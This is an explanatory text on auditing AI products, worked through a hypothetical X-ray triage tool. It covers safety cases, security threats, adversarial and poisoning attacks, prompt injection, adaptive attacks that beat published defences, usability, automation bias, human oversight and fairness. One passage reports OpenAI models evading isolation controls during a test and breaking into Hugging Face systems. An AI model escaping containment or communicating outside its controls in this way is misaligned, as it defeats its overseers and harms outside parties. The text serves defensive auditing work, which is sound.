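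A more basic criticism is that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Their writers usually want the product released, so they start from the claim that it is safe and look for evidence to support it. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, but the official review found in 2009 that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence.

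The usual response is independent challenge, where someone with no stake in the release tries to refute the argument. For the X-ray software, the provider could pay a radiologist from another hospital a fixed fee, regardless of the outcome, to look for patients whom the argument overlooks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a larger arrangement, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

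The reply is convincing only if critics can see unfavourable evidence and publish their objections. Even then, it answers Greenblatt only in part, since a team can collect and challenge evidence without writing a safety case. But a written argument makes the challenge easier because it shows critics which assumptions to question, such as those about the night staff's habits, which nobody would think to check from the sensitivity figure alone.

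### Auditing cybersecurity

A cybersecurity audit starts with a list of what attackers could want and who they might be. For the X-ray product, the assets include patients' images, the model, the score threshold and the order of the queue. Likely attackers are criminals seeking a ransom, dismissed employees or competitors who want to copy the model.

The auditor then maps the entry points: the network that delivers images, remote maintenance accounts, the update server, software libraries from other companies, and the suppliers of training data. For each threat, the auditor compares the possible harm with the effort an attacker would need.

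| Threat | Entry point | Possible harm | Effort | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals lock the server and demand a ransom | Maintenance account | Scoring stops; patients' data leak | Low | High |
| An insider changes the score threshold | Administrator account | The software stops marking images and nobody notices | Low | High |
| Someone corrupts the training data | Data supplier | The model misses certain kinds of image | Medium | Medium |
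| Someone alters a single X-ray | Hospital network | One patient's image loses its priority | High | Low |

The first two threats would exist in ordinary software. An audit that covers only attacks on the model could miss the password that a technician uses in every hospital. After ranking the threats, the auditor has specialists try to break into a copy of the system, starting with the high-priority threats, and checks whether anyone at the provider or the hospital notices the attempt.

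### Attacks specific to AI

If attackers can change training images or labels, they can make the model worse overall or teach it to fail on images with a particular feature. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the second problem because the test images do not contain that feature. The auditor therefore checks where the data came from, who could change them and whether the provider would notice a change.

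An attacker can also change an input so slightly that people don't notice, but the model gives a different answer. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports that comparative studies consistently find chest X-ray models vulnerable to this. Models remain somewhat vulnerable even after developers train them on manipulated images, and one pattern of changes can work on many images. In a hospital, though, an attacker would first have to get into the network that carries the X-rays, and could then do more damage by deleting them.

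Attackers can target products built on language models by hiding instructions in a web page or an email. When the product reads the text, the model may follow those instructions instead of the user's request. This attack does not affect the X-ray software because it reads only images. If the provider added a language model to read doctors' referral letters, the auditor would have to add this attack to the list.

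Finally, attackers can extract information by studying a model's answers or, if they have a copy, its weights. They may imitate the model or reconstruct some of its training data, which for medical images would violate patients' privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that few developers test their defences against attackers who adapt to them. Even a fairly thorough test of one defence missed a weakness because the testers had not combined two changes to the attack.

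### Why failure rates do not describe attackers

Suppose that random damage to an image makes the software miss a collapsed lung once in 10,000 times. The provider might accept this rate for accidents. But an attacker who can try 30,000 random alterations has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An attacker who learns from each attempt needs far fewer of them, and can then reuse the alteration that works. The figure of one in 10,000 also does not measure how often attacks will happen, which depends on what attackers could gain.

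Combining defences is less effective against attackers than against random faults. If two checks each let through 1 per cent of random faults and fail independently, only one fault in 10,000 passes both. But an attacker looks for an input that passes both, or avoids the checks by using a stolen password. The table of threats therefore ranks effort and harm instead of giving probabilities.

Fixed tests of defences against manipulated images can be misleading. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that researchers bypassed ten detection methods in an early study, seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference in another, and all thirteen defences in a third. Some newer defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only some of the changes that are too small for people to see.

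*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against hidden instructions and against users who try to obtain forbidden answers. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The paper used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker observes the result of each attempt and improves the next. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

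Two of these defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard test had a success rate as low as 1 per cent, but an automated search that adapted to the defence exceeded 95 per cent against both. In a competition with over 500 participants, entrants also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

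The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and used different tests for different defences, so their figures cannot be used to rank the defences or predict how often a customer will suffer an attack. The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is still too large to ignore. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found a gap in tests on a small language model, where defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive ones.

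An auditor should give the testers full knowledge of the defence, a realistic budget, and time to improve their attacks, and should record all three with the result. A provider should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can achieve. For example, if an email assistant cannot send messages without the user's confirmation, a hidden instruction can do less harm.

### Updates, incidents and the Cyber Resilience Act

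New weaknesses will appear after release, so the auditor checks whether the provider can repair them quickly. The provider needs a list of all the software libraries in the product, because otherwise it may not know that a newly discovered weakness affects the product. The product should install only updates with the provider's digital signature, which a tester can check by trying to install an altered update. The tester can also send the provider an invented report of a break-in on a Friday evening, when few staff may be working, to see who answers, who can shut the product down and when hospitals hear about it.

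In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this compulsory for products with digital elements, from apps to baby monitors. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw, or that a severe security incident has occurred, have had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The remaining duties apply from December 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*).

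Most of the standards are unfinished. The first appeared on 18 November 2026 and contains general principles for managing security from design to the end of support, while over 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Those in preparation include detailed requirements for particular products, such as browsers and routers. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, had started the approval process for 17. As with the AI Act, only standards listed in the Official Journal give a manufacturer a presumption of conformity.

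The X-ray software is exempt because the Act excludes products covered by the medical device regulation, which has its own security requirements. The exemption does not cover the operating system or router that the hospital uses with the software, and a weakness in either can still affect it.

### How safety and security affect each other

The safety case for the X-ray software rests on tests of version 2.1. If an intruder changes the model or the threshold, the hospital is using an untested product, and the evidence for the first sub-claim no longer applies. Switching off the limit on overtaking undermines the second sub-claim. The argument therefore needs another sub-claim, that the hospital runs the software the testers examined. The provider can support it by having the software check its files and settings against signed originals at every start, and by showing that testers could not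 get around this check.

An AI agent may itself break into other systems. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models evaded the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models used an internal service for software packages to reach the internet and to exchange messages between agents that should have been isolated from each other. A weakness in an ordinary software tool would have invalidated a safety argument that relied on isolation.

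Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate, despite efforts to combine them. Separate teams can still do the work, but the auditor should ask the security team how someone could disable each safety measure.

Security fixes can also make the software less safe. A new version of the library that opens image files may round brightness values differently, which shifts scores near the threshold. A virus scanner may delay each image so long that the software misses its two-minute limit, and an automatic restart may interrupt scoring on a busy night. But if the provider repeats every test before releasing a fix, hospitals remain exposed to a known weakness for weeks.

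The provider can prepare for this conflict by keeping a fixed set of several thousand images and scoring them before and after each fix. If all the scores are identical and response times have not changed, the earlier performance results still apply and the fix can go out the same day. If scores have changed, someone has to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of new errors. In the meantime, the hospital can switch the software off and return to the old queue, if it still has enough radiologists to read the images in time.

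## Checking usability and human oversight

The safety case for the X-ray software assumes that a radiologist opens every image promptly and recognises any collapsed lung. Tests of the software alone cannot confirm this. In a usability check, testers watch the intended users in a realistic setting to find out whether they can use the product without making errors that cause harm.

Users can like a product and still misunderstand it. For example, a radiologist may praise the tidy screen but read the label "not scored" as "nothing found". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore advises manufacturers to observe users as well as question them. According to the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), a person can make several errors in a test, notice none of them and have no complaints afterwards.

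### From the users to the final test

Medical device manufacturers usually follow the standard IEC 62366-1 (IEC, 2015), which addresses usability only as it relates to safety. It covers correct use and use errors. Manufacturers can also use it to identify abnormal use, such as sabotage, but not to assess its risks.

The provider first describes the users and their settings. For the X-ray software, the users include a radiologist in a quiet reading room by day, a tired junior doctor who also answers the telephone at night, and the technician who installs updates. The provider then goes through each user's tasks and looks for errors that could cause harm.

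| Task | Possible error | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open marked images first | The radiologist has sorted the list by patient name | A collapsed lung waits |
| Notice that an image has no score | The radiologist takes it for an unmarked image | False reassurance |
| Return to a marked image after a phone call | The radiologist forgets it | A collapsed lung waits |
| Restore the settings after an update | The technician mistypes the threshold | The software marks almost nothing |

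The FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. It advises manufacturers to judge use errors mainly by severity, because their probability is very hard to determine and many are discovered only by watching people use the device.

Early tests are meant to improve the design. For example, a few radiologists might try a prototype and say what they are thinking as they use it. If three out of five overlook a small yellow dot beside a marked image, the developers can replace it with the word "urgent" and test again the following week.

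The final test uses the finished product and its actual manual, and the conditions must resemble real work, including dim light and interruptions. Participants no longer think aloud, because people don't normally do so at work. They receive the same training as customers, and some time passes before the test so that it accounts for what people forget. The provider's employees should not take part. Observers record errors as well as close calls, in which a user makes a mistake but notices in time.

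After the test, an interviewer asks neutral questions to find the cause of each error. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. The observers cannot tell why, but in the interviews the participants say that the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error report the same difficulty. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again. The FDA would not have accepted a promise of extra training or a clearer manual without new test data, which is consistent with the low rank of warnings among protective measures.

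The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026, though Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) found no fundamental change in what the FDA expects of the final test. IEC 62366-1 is less strict. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, points out that it does not require the final evaluation to be a test with representative users. An auditor who reads that a product complies with the standard should therefore still ask whether anyone has watched a radiologist use the product.

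### What fifteen users can reveal

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. The IEC standard gives no number, and OpenRegulatory (2023) reports that auditors seem to accept five. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that it appears at least once among n participants is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a problem that affects one user in ten, 15 participants give 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 per cent.

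| Users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 76% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 14% | 26% |

An experiment that the FDA cites seems more encouraging. Sixty people tried out a piece of software, and samples of 15 of them found 97 per cent of the known problems on average. Samples of five found 86 per cent on average but only 55 per cent at worst. The known problems were those found in testing, so the figures leave out any rare problem that nobody encountered. The FDA also notes a weakness in the formula, which treats all users as equally likely to run into a problem.

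Such a test finds problems but does not measure how often rare errors occur. If none of the 15 radiologists forgets a marked image, the true share of radiologists who would forget one could still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To learn more from so few people, testers can provoke the error by making the telephone ring whenever a participant has just opened a marked image.

### The burden of false alarms

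In the example hospital, software that just meets the provider's two performance thresholds produces 950 true marks and 4,900 false ones a year, so only about one mark in six is right.

Radiologists learn from experience how reliable the marks are. With these figures, any ten marks in a row have a 17 per cent chance of all being false. After a few such runs, a radiologist may start to finish the current case before opening the marked one, and five times out of six this does no harm. The FDA's guidance includes a similar hypothetical case, in which a device has raised repeated false alarms and the user therefore ignores a true warning that it is overheating.

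Suppose that radiologists leave one in five of the patients the software correctly marks until their ordinary turn. Then 190 patients lose their priority, on top of the 50 whose collapsed lung the software misses. If one in 50 of these delays causes serious harm, as the provider assumed for misses, the hospital should expect almost five cases of serious harm a year instead of one. The software's sensitivity is still 95 per cent, but the software and radiologists together give priority to only 76 per cent of the patients who need it.

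The developers would have to reduce false alarms from 10 to about 2 per cent of the images without a collapsed lung for half of the marks to be right. They would need a better model to do this, because raising the present model's threshold would also make it miss more cases. The share of correct marks also varies between customers. Where only one image in 200 shows a collapsed lung, about one in 22 of the software's marks is right.

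An auditor can look for this effect in the product's logs by comparing how long marked images waited in the first week and in the third month. If the median wait has risen from four minutes to fifteen while staffing has stayed the same, the radiologists have probably stopped hurrying.

### Automation bias

People can also trust a product too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

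*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
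|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| 5 very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The researchers had made up the suggestions, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a product in use. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm from bad advice.

A later pilot study, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, did include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less closely at these images. On the 14 cases with false prompts, they raised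 fewer false alarms than they had alone. The study is small, but it suggests that a missing mark can be more dangerous than a false one, which is a concern for a product that gives no warning when it misses a cancer.

Experience may offer some protection against automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings influenced inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. But the study had only nine readers, and even the most experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment did much worse when the advice was wrong.

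#### Doctors who use language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

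Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice was altered in three cases scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from those three cases, it was about 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the errors probably did worse than the average suggests. The trial had no group that worked unaided, so it cannot show whether physicians would be better off without the model.

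In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions. The physicians then saw a language model's answer to each question, with its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

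In 48 of these decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The researchers did not vary the sources at random, and physicians already persuaded by the model's answer may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, the result is a reason not to treat citations as a safeguard.

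### Testing the claim that a human checks the output

Providers often answer doubts about a model by saying that a human checks its output. Whether that check helps depends on how well the person and the product work together, which testers can measure. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials in which doctors working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone, so nobody should assume that adding a person, or a model, improves the result.

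Suppose that radiologists working alone overlook 100 of 1,000 collapsed lungs. The software marks 950 of the 1,000, and radiologists using it overlook 38 of those. The provider assumes that they still overlook one in ten of the 50 unmarked cases, which adds five and brings the total to 43. If the missing mark reassures them and they overlook four in ten, they miss 20 of the unmarked cases and the total is 58. That is still a clear improvement on 100, but the radiologists overlook four times as many of the software's misses as the provider assumes.

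To find out which figure is right, testers have radiologists read images in three conditions: without the software, with correct outputs, and with planted wrong ones. Different radiologists see the same image in different conditions, so nobody reads it twice. The unaided condition is essential because a radiologist who misses a collapsed lung that the software failed to mark might also have missed it without the software. Testers should also count how often people reject correct outputs, an error that *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* calls algorithmic aversion.

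Human oversight has to be measured on the model's wrong outputs, since an average over all outputs can hide poor oversight. In a trial of an AI model for lung tissue samples, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the model's output in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 per cent. In 12 of these, they had adopted a wrong output. But the model was wrong only 120 times, so they adopted about one in ten of its wrong outputs. A hospital needs this rate to predict what will happen if the model gets worse.

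A high rate of agreement with a system's recommendations proves little about how carefully people review them. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed 95 per cent of the recommendations. But careful officers would also do this if 95 per cent of the recommendations were right.

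The X-ray software misses a collapsed lung on about one image in 1,000, so a test that planted errors at that rate would need far too many images. If testers plant errors much more often, participants may become suspicious and more alert than they are at work, which makes the oversight look better than it is. With the hospital's consent, testers can instead add archived images to the ordinary queue over several weeks and remove them before anyone acts on the reports.

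#### Time, authority and information

People who can detect a system's errors during a test may be unable to act on them at work. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. *TechDispatch* recounts that advisers had the right to override the algorithm, but they had too many clients and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

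For the X-ray product, an auditor can calculate how long a radiologist has for each image by dividing the length of a shift by the number of images. At 20 images an hour, that is three minutes, including the report and any phone calls. To check whether staff have the authority to overrule the software, the auditor can ask for recent examples and find out what happened to the staff involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that overriding a system must not harm anyone's career, even where managers measure how many cases people get through. As for information, radiologists can see the X-ray, but they also need to know that the software does much worse on bedside images.

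### The AI Act's duty and the objection about blame

The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk products so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a product must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the product safely. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 26 as requiring deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

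Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection against it, as the physicians in Pakistan were still susceptible after 20 hours of training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The Act's word "effectively" requires more than awareness, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that a threshold for effectiveness is hard to set without an objective measure of "safe enough". A provider can take the threshold from its own risk analysis. If that analysis assumes that radiologists find nine in ten collapsed lungs that the product did not mark, an oversight test has to confirm that figure.

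A more serious objection is that oversight can shift the blame to someone who had no real chance of detecting the error. *TechDispatch* cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, the person nearest the technology takes the blame and so protects it. In the X-ray example, a junior doctor might overlook a faint collapsed lung on an unmarked bedside image at three in the morning. The provider could then point to the instruction to read every image carefully.

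The strength of the objection depends on what the overseer can see. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), overseers can detect errors effectively only if the errors are detectable, the overseers can identify them and the available interventions work. A radiologist can judge the image independently. A bank clerk who sees only a credit score has nothing to compare it with, so the provider should not count the clerk as a protective measure.

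Testing answers part of the objection. If radiologists find only 60 per cent of the unmarked collapsed lungs in a realistic test, the provider has to use that figure in its risk analysis and either reduce the remaining risk or justify it. After an accident, the file would then show that the provider had expected such misses. This would make it harder to treat the junior doctor's error as a surprise, though it would not settle who is liable.

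### Designing for better oversight

One way to reduce automation bias is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The X-ray software cannot fully support this, because it has to sort the queue before anyone reads the images. It could hide the mark once an image is open, but the image's place in the queue would still reveal a lot about the software's judgement.

Explanations do not always help users catch a model's errors. *TechDispatch* describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with a model's help. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Training with real failures looks more promising. *TechDispatch* cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. The X-ray provider could show every new user a dozen collapsed lungs that the software missed, most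 of them on bedside images.

A product can also flag the outputs that users should check more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this idea with 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

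The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial does not show which one helped. The traffic light came from the average rating of three other language models, and it may show green when all three make the same mistake. A provider that adds such a signal to its product therefore has to repeat the oversight test, including some wrong outputs marked green.

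## Checking fairness and other ethical questions

The ethical part of the trustworthiness check is about the people a product affects, such as the patients in the X-ray software's queue. Unlike the radiologist, who can overrule the software, they usually do not know that it exists. The auditor asks whether anyone should build the product for its intended purpose, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and whether the people it affects can understand and contest a result.

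### What the law leaves open

The purpose can be wrong even if the model is accurate. Suppose a health insurer wants to run the X-ray model on old images to find customers who once had a collapsed lung, because many of them will have another. The model would work as well as it does in the hospital, and the insurer might make this use lawful by having customers sign a consent form. An auditor could still object that customers gain nothing and that those who refuse to sign may have to pay more.

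In the hospital, the software's benefits and errors fall on different patients. Patients whose collapsed lung it finds gain the most. Bedside patients gain less, because it misses one in five of their cases. Patients with severe pneumonia gain nothing, and on a busy shift their images may wait three minutes longer while marked images are read first. That delay may be justified if it saves someone else's life, but somebody has to make that judgement, and they can't base it on the software's sensitivity alone.

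A patient whose image waited five hours can find out why only if the hospital has told her that software sorts the queue, the logs record what happened to her image, and someone has the authority to answer her. Poretschkin and colleagues want affected people to learn how a product works, what its risks are and how they can complain. A complaint may still change the outcome for a rejected loan applicant, but the X-ray patient can complain only after the delay, so a right to contest protects her less than a limit on other images overtaking hers.

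Ethics and law overlap most in discrimination and data protection. If the software missed far more collapsed lungs in one ethnic group, the auditor would have both a legal and an ethical finding. But discrimination law protects people with certain characteristics, such as sex, age, religion or disability, and being too ill to go to the radiology department may not count. An ethics audit can still include bedside patients.

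Checking fairness can conflict with data protection. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, an auditor needs data on patients' ethnic origin, which data protection law restricts. One solution is for the hospital to do the comparison itself and give the auditor only the totals.

For many products, ethics is almost the only standard available. The AI Act generally leaves providers of minimal-risk systems to adopt voluntary codes of conduct (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2025).

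### The steps of an ethics-based audit

The criteria in an ethics-based audit are moral principles, which the provider first chooses and justifies. According to *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022), published guidelines tend to agree on five: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, and being able to explain a system and answer for it. The provider should also give reasons for any principle it leaves out. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people who do this work, mostly in private companies, and found that their audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability. These subjects have the most technical tools, but they do not cover whether the product should exist.

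Next, the provider identifies the people the product affects and consults them. For the X-ray software, these include former patients who had a collapsed lung, relatives of intensive-care patients, radiologists and night nurses. Concrete questions work better than asking people whether they value fairness. For example, the provider could ask former patients how much longer they would have been willing to wait so that someone with a collapsed lung could go first. It should record what it changed in response, because if nothing changed, the consultation may have been a formality.

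Many audits are weak at this step. Schiff and colleagues found little robust involvement of the people concerned. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 161 studies, found that companies have begun to involve users and outside experts, though often with friction.

The auditor then turns each principle into a question that evidence can answer.

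| Principle | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Do patients with other urgent conditions wait longer? | Waiting times for unmarked images before and after installation |
| Justice | Does the software find collapsed lungs equally well in women and men? | Sensitivity by sex on an independent sample |
| Autonomy | Can radiologists open images in a different order without having to defend it? | Interviews; share of images opened out of order |
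| Explaining and answering | Can a patient find out why her image waited? | A trial request to the hospital, answered from the logs |

Some answers will conflict. A lower threshold for bedside images would find more collapsed lungs among the sickest patients, but the extra false alarms would delay everyone else. The provider records the options, who would be worse off under each, which one it chose and why. It also names the person who made the choice, such as its medical director. The auditor should not make this choice, because she would then be checking her own decision.

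### One principle in the Fraunhofer catalogue

Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalog, by Poretschkin and colleagues, shows how to assess a product against a principle such as fairness. The assessor first rates how much protection people need. For example, the rating is high if a product controls access to essential services and low if it only predicts machine failures. An auditor should check a low rating carefully because it ends the examination of fairness. The X-ray software should get a high rating because it affects how soon a seriously ill patient sees a doctor.

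In the risk analysis, the provider lists the groups the product might disadvantage. The catalogue's starting list follows German equal treatment law, and the provider adds any other groups at risk in this use of the product. The provider also states which differences in treatment it considers justified. In the catalogue's example, an insurer may have good reason to charge by age, but charging men and women different premiums for car insurance is undesirable.

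Suppose the X-ray provider is concerned about women because they account for only a third of the collapsed lung cases in its training data. Its objective is for women with a collapsed lung to receive priority as reliably as men. As its criterion, the provider chooses equal sensitivity from the 19 formal definitions of fairness listed in the catalogue. The catalogue also requires the provider to set a target range and justify it. The provider allows a gap in sensitivity of at most 3 percentage points. That would mean up to 30 additional misses per 1,000 women with a collapsed lung and, if one miss in 50 causes serious harm, 0.6 additional serious harms.

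The catalogue groups possible measures by where they take effect. The provider can add images of women to the training data, make the training procedure penalise misses in women more heavily, correct the model's output in the surrounding software, or monitor sensitivity by sex after release. It does not have to take all of these measures, but it should justify leaving out important ones.

In the final test, the software detects 133 of 140 collapsed lungs in women (95.0 per cent) and 255 of 260 in men (98.1 per cent). The gap of 3.1 points is just outside the target, and because the groups are small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 8 points. Under the catalogue, the provider records the deviation and rates the remaining risk as negligible, acceptable though not negligible, or unacceptable, so missing the target does not automatically fail the product.

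A product cannot be judged "trustworthy" if it has an unacceptable risk in any area that needs medium or high protection. A product with a risk that is not negligible can be judged trustworthy only if the provider can show that the risk is hard to avoid because reducing it would increase another risk. The X-ray provider would struggle to show this, because it could collect more images of women without making the product worse for anyone else. It would have to collect them and test again.

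The method links a moral principle to a numerical claim that a test can refute, but the provider has to supply the number. The catalogue leaves out some wider questions, such as whether people lose skills when they rely on a product, so an auditor has to add them.

### Why fairness requires a choice

The provider could have chosen a different definition, and often no product can satisfy all of them. Let p be the share of a group's images that show a collapsed lung, s the sensitivity, f the false alarm rate (the share of the other images that the software marks) and v the share of marks that are right. Correct marks then make up p × s of the group's images and false alarms (1 − p) × f, so

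v = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Solving for f gives

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

If s and v are the same in two groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ too. Suppose 4 per cent of men's X-rays and 2 per cent of women's at a hospital show a collapsed lung, and the software has a sensitivity of 95 per cent for both.

| Per 1,000 images | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | 40 | 20 |
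| Correct marks | 38 | 19 |
| False alarms if one mark in five is right in both groups | 152 (15.8%) | 76 (7.8%) |
| Share of marks that are right if the false alarm rate is 10% in both groups | 28% | 16% |

The provider can make a mark equally reliable for men and women, or make false alarms equally common, but not both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the formula behind this trade-off to explain the dispute over the reoffending tool COMPAS. In ProPublica's Florida data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Even if the tool's sensitivity and the reliability of its high-risk ratings were equal for both groups, black defendants who did not reoffend would be about 1.6 times as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not. The actual figure was nearly twice as likely, because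 the tool's sensitivity also differed between the groups.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for products that give a probability instead of a yes or no. It considers three fairness requirements for two groups of people. A given score should mean the same probability in both groups, people who have the predicted condition should receive the same average score in both, and so should people who do not have it. All three requirements can be met only if the condition is equally common in both groups or the predictions are perfect. The result also applies to human judges and doctors, so replacing the software with people would not remove the conflict.

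Any three of the four figures determine the fourth, so an auditor can check a provider's report for errors. For men in this hospital, a report that gives a sensitivity of 95 per cent, 20 per cent of marks correct and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent must be wrong. The auditor can also reject the excuse that unfairness is mathematically inevitable. If a better model raised the share of correct marks from 20 to 50 per cent at the same sensitivity, the false alarm rates would fall to 4.0 and 1.9 per cent, and the gap between them would shrink from 8 points to 2.

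The auditor should also question whether p is accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as future arrest, so if the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, more of its residents will appear to reoffend. Similarly, if radiologists had overlooked collapsed lungs more often in women than in men, the condition would seem rarer in women than it is.

To choose between definitions of fairness, the provider has to consider how each type of error affects people. A defendant may lose his freedom because of a false alarm, which is a strong argument for equal false alarm rates in court. For X-ray patients, equal sensitivity matters most, because a miss can kill, while a false alarm only means seeing a doctor sooner. Reliability also matters, because if only 16 per cent of the marks on women's images are right, compared with 28 per cent on men's, radiologists may learn to hurry less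 for women. The logged waiting times would show this.

### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit in late 2021. The company had published principles for its use of data and AI a year earlier. A professional services firm used interviews and documents to examine how the company governed AI and to study selected projects in depth. It did not test any models or review code or data, and one employee objected, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The audit still took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work.

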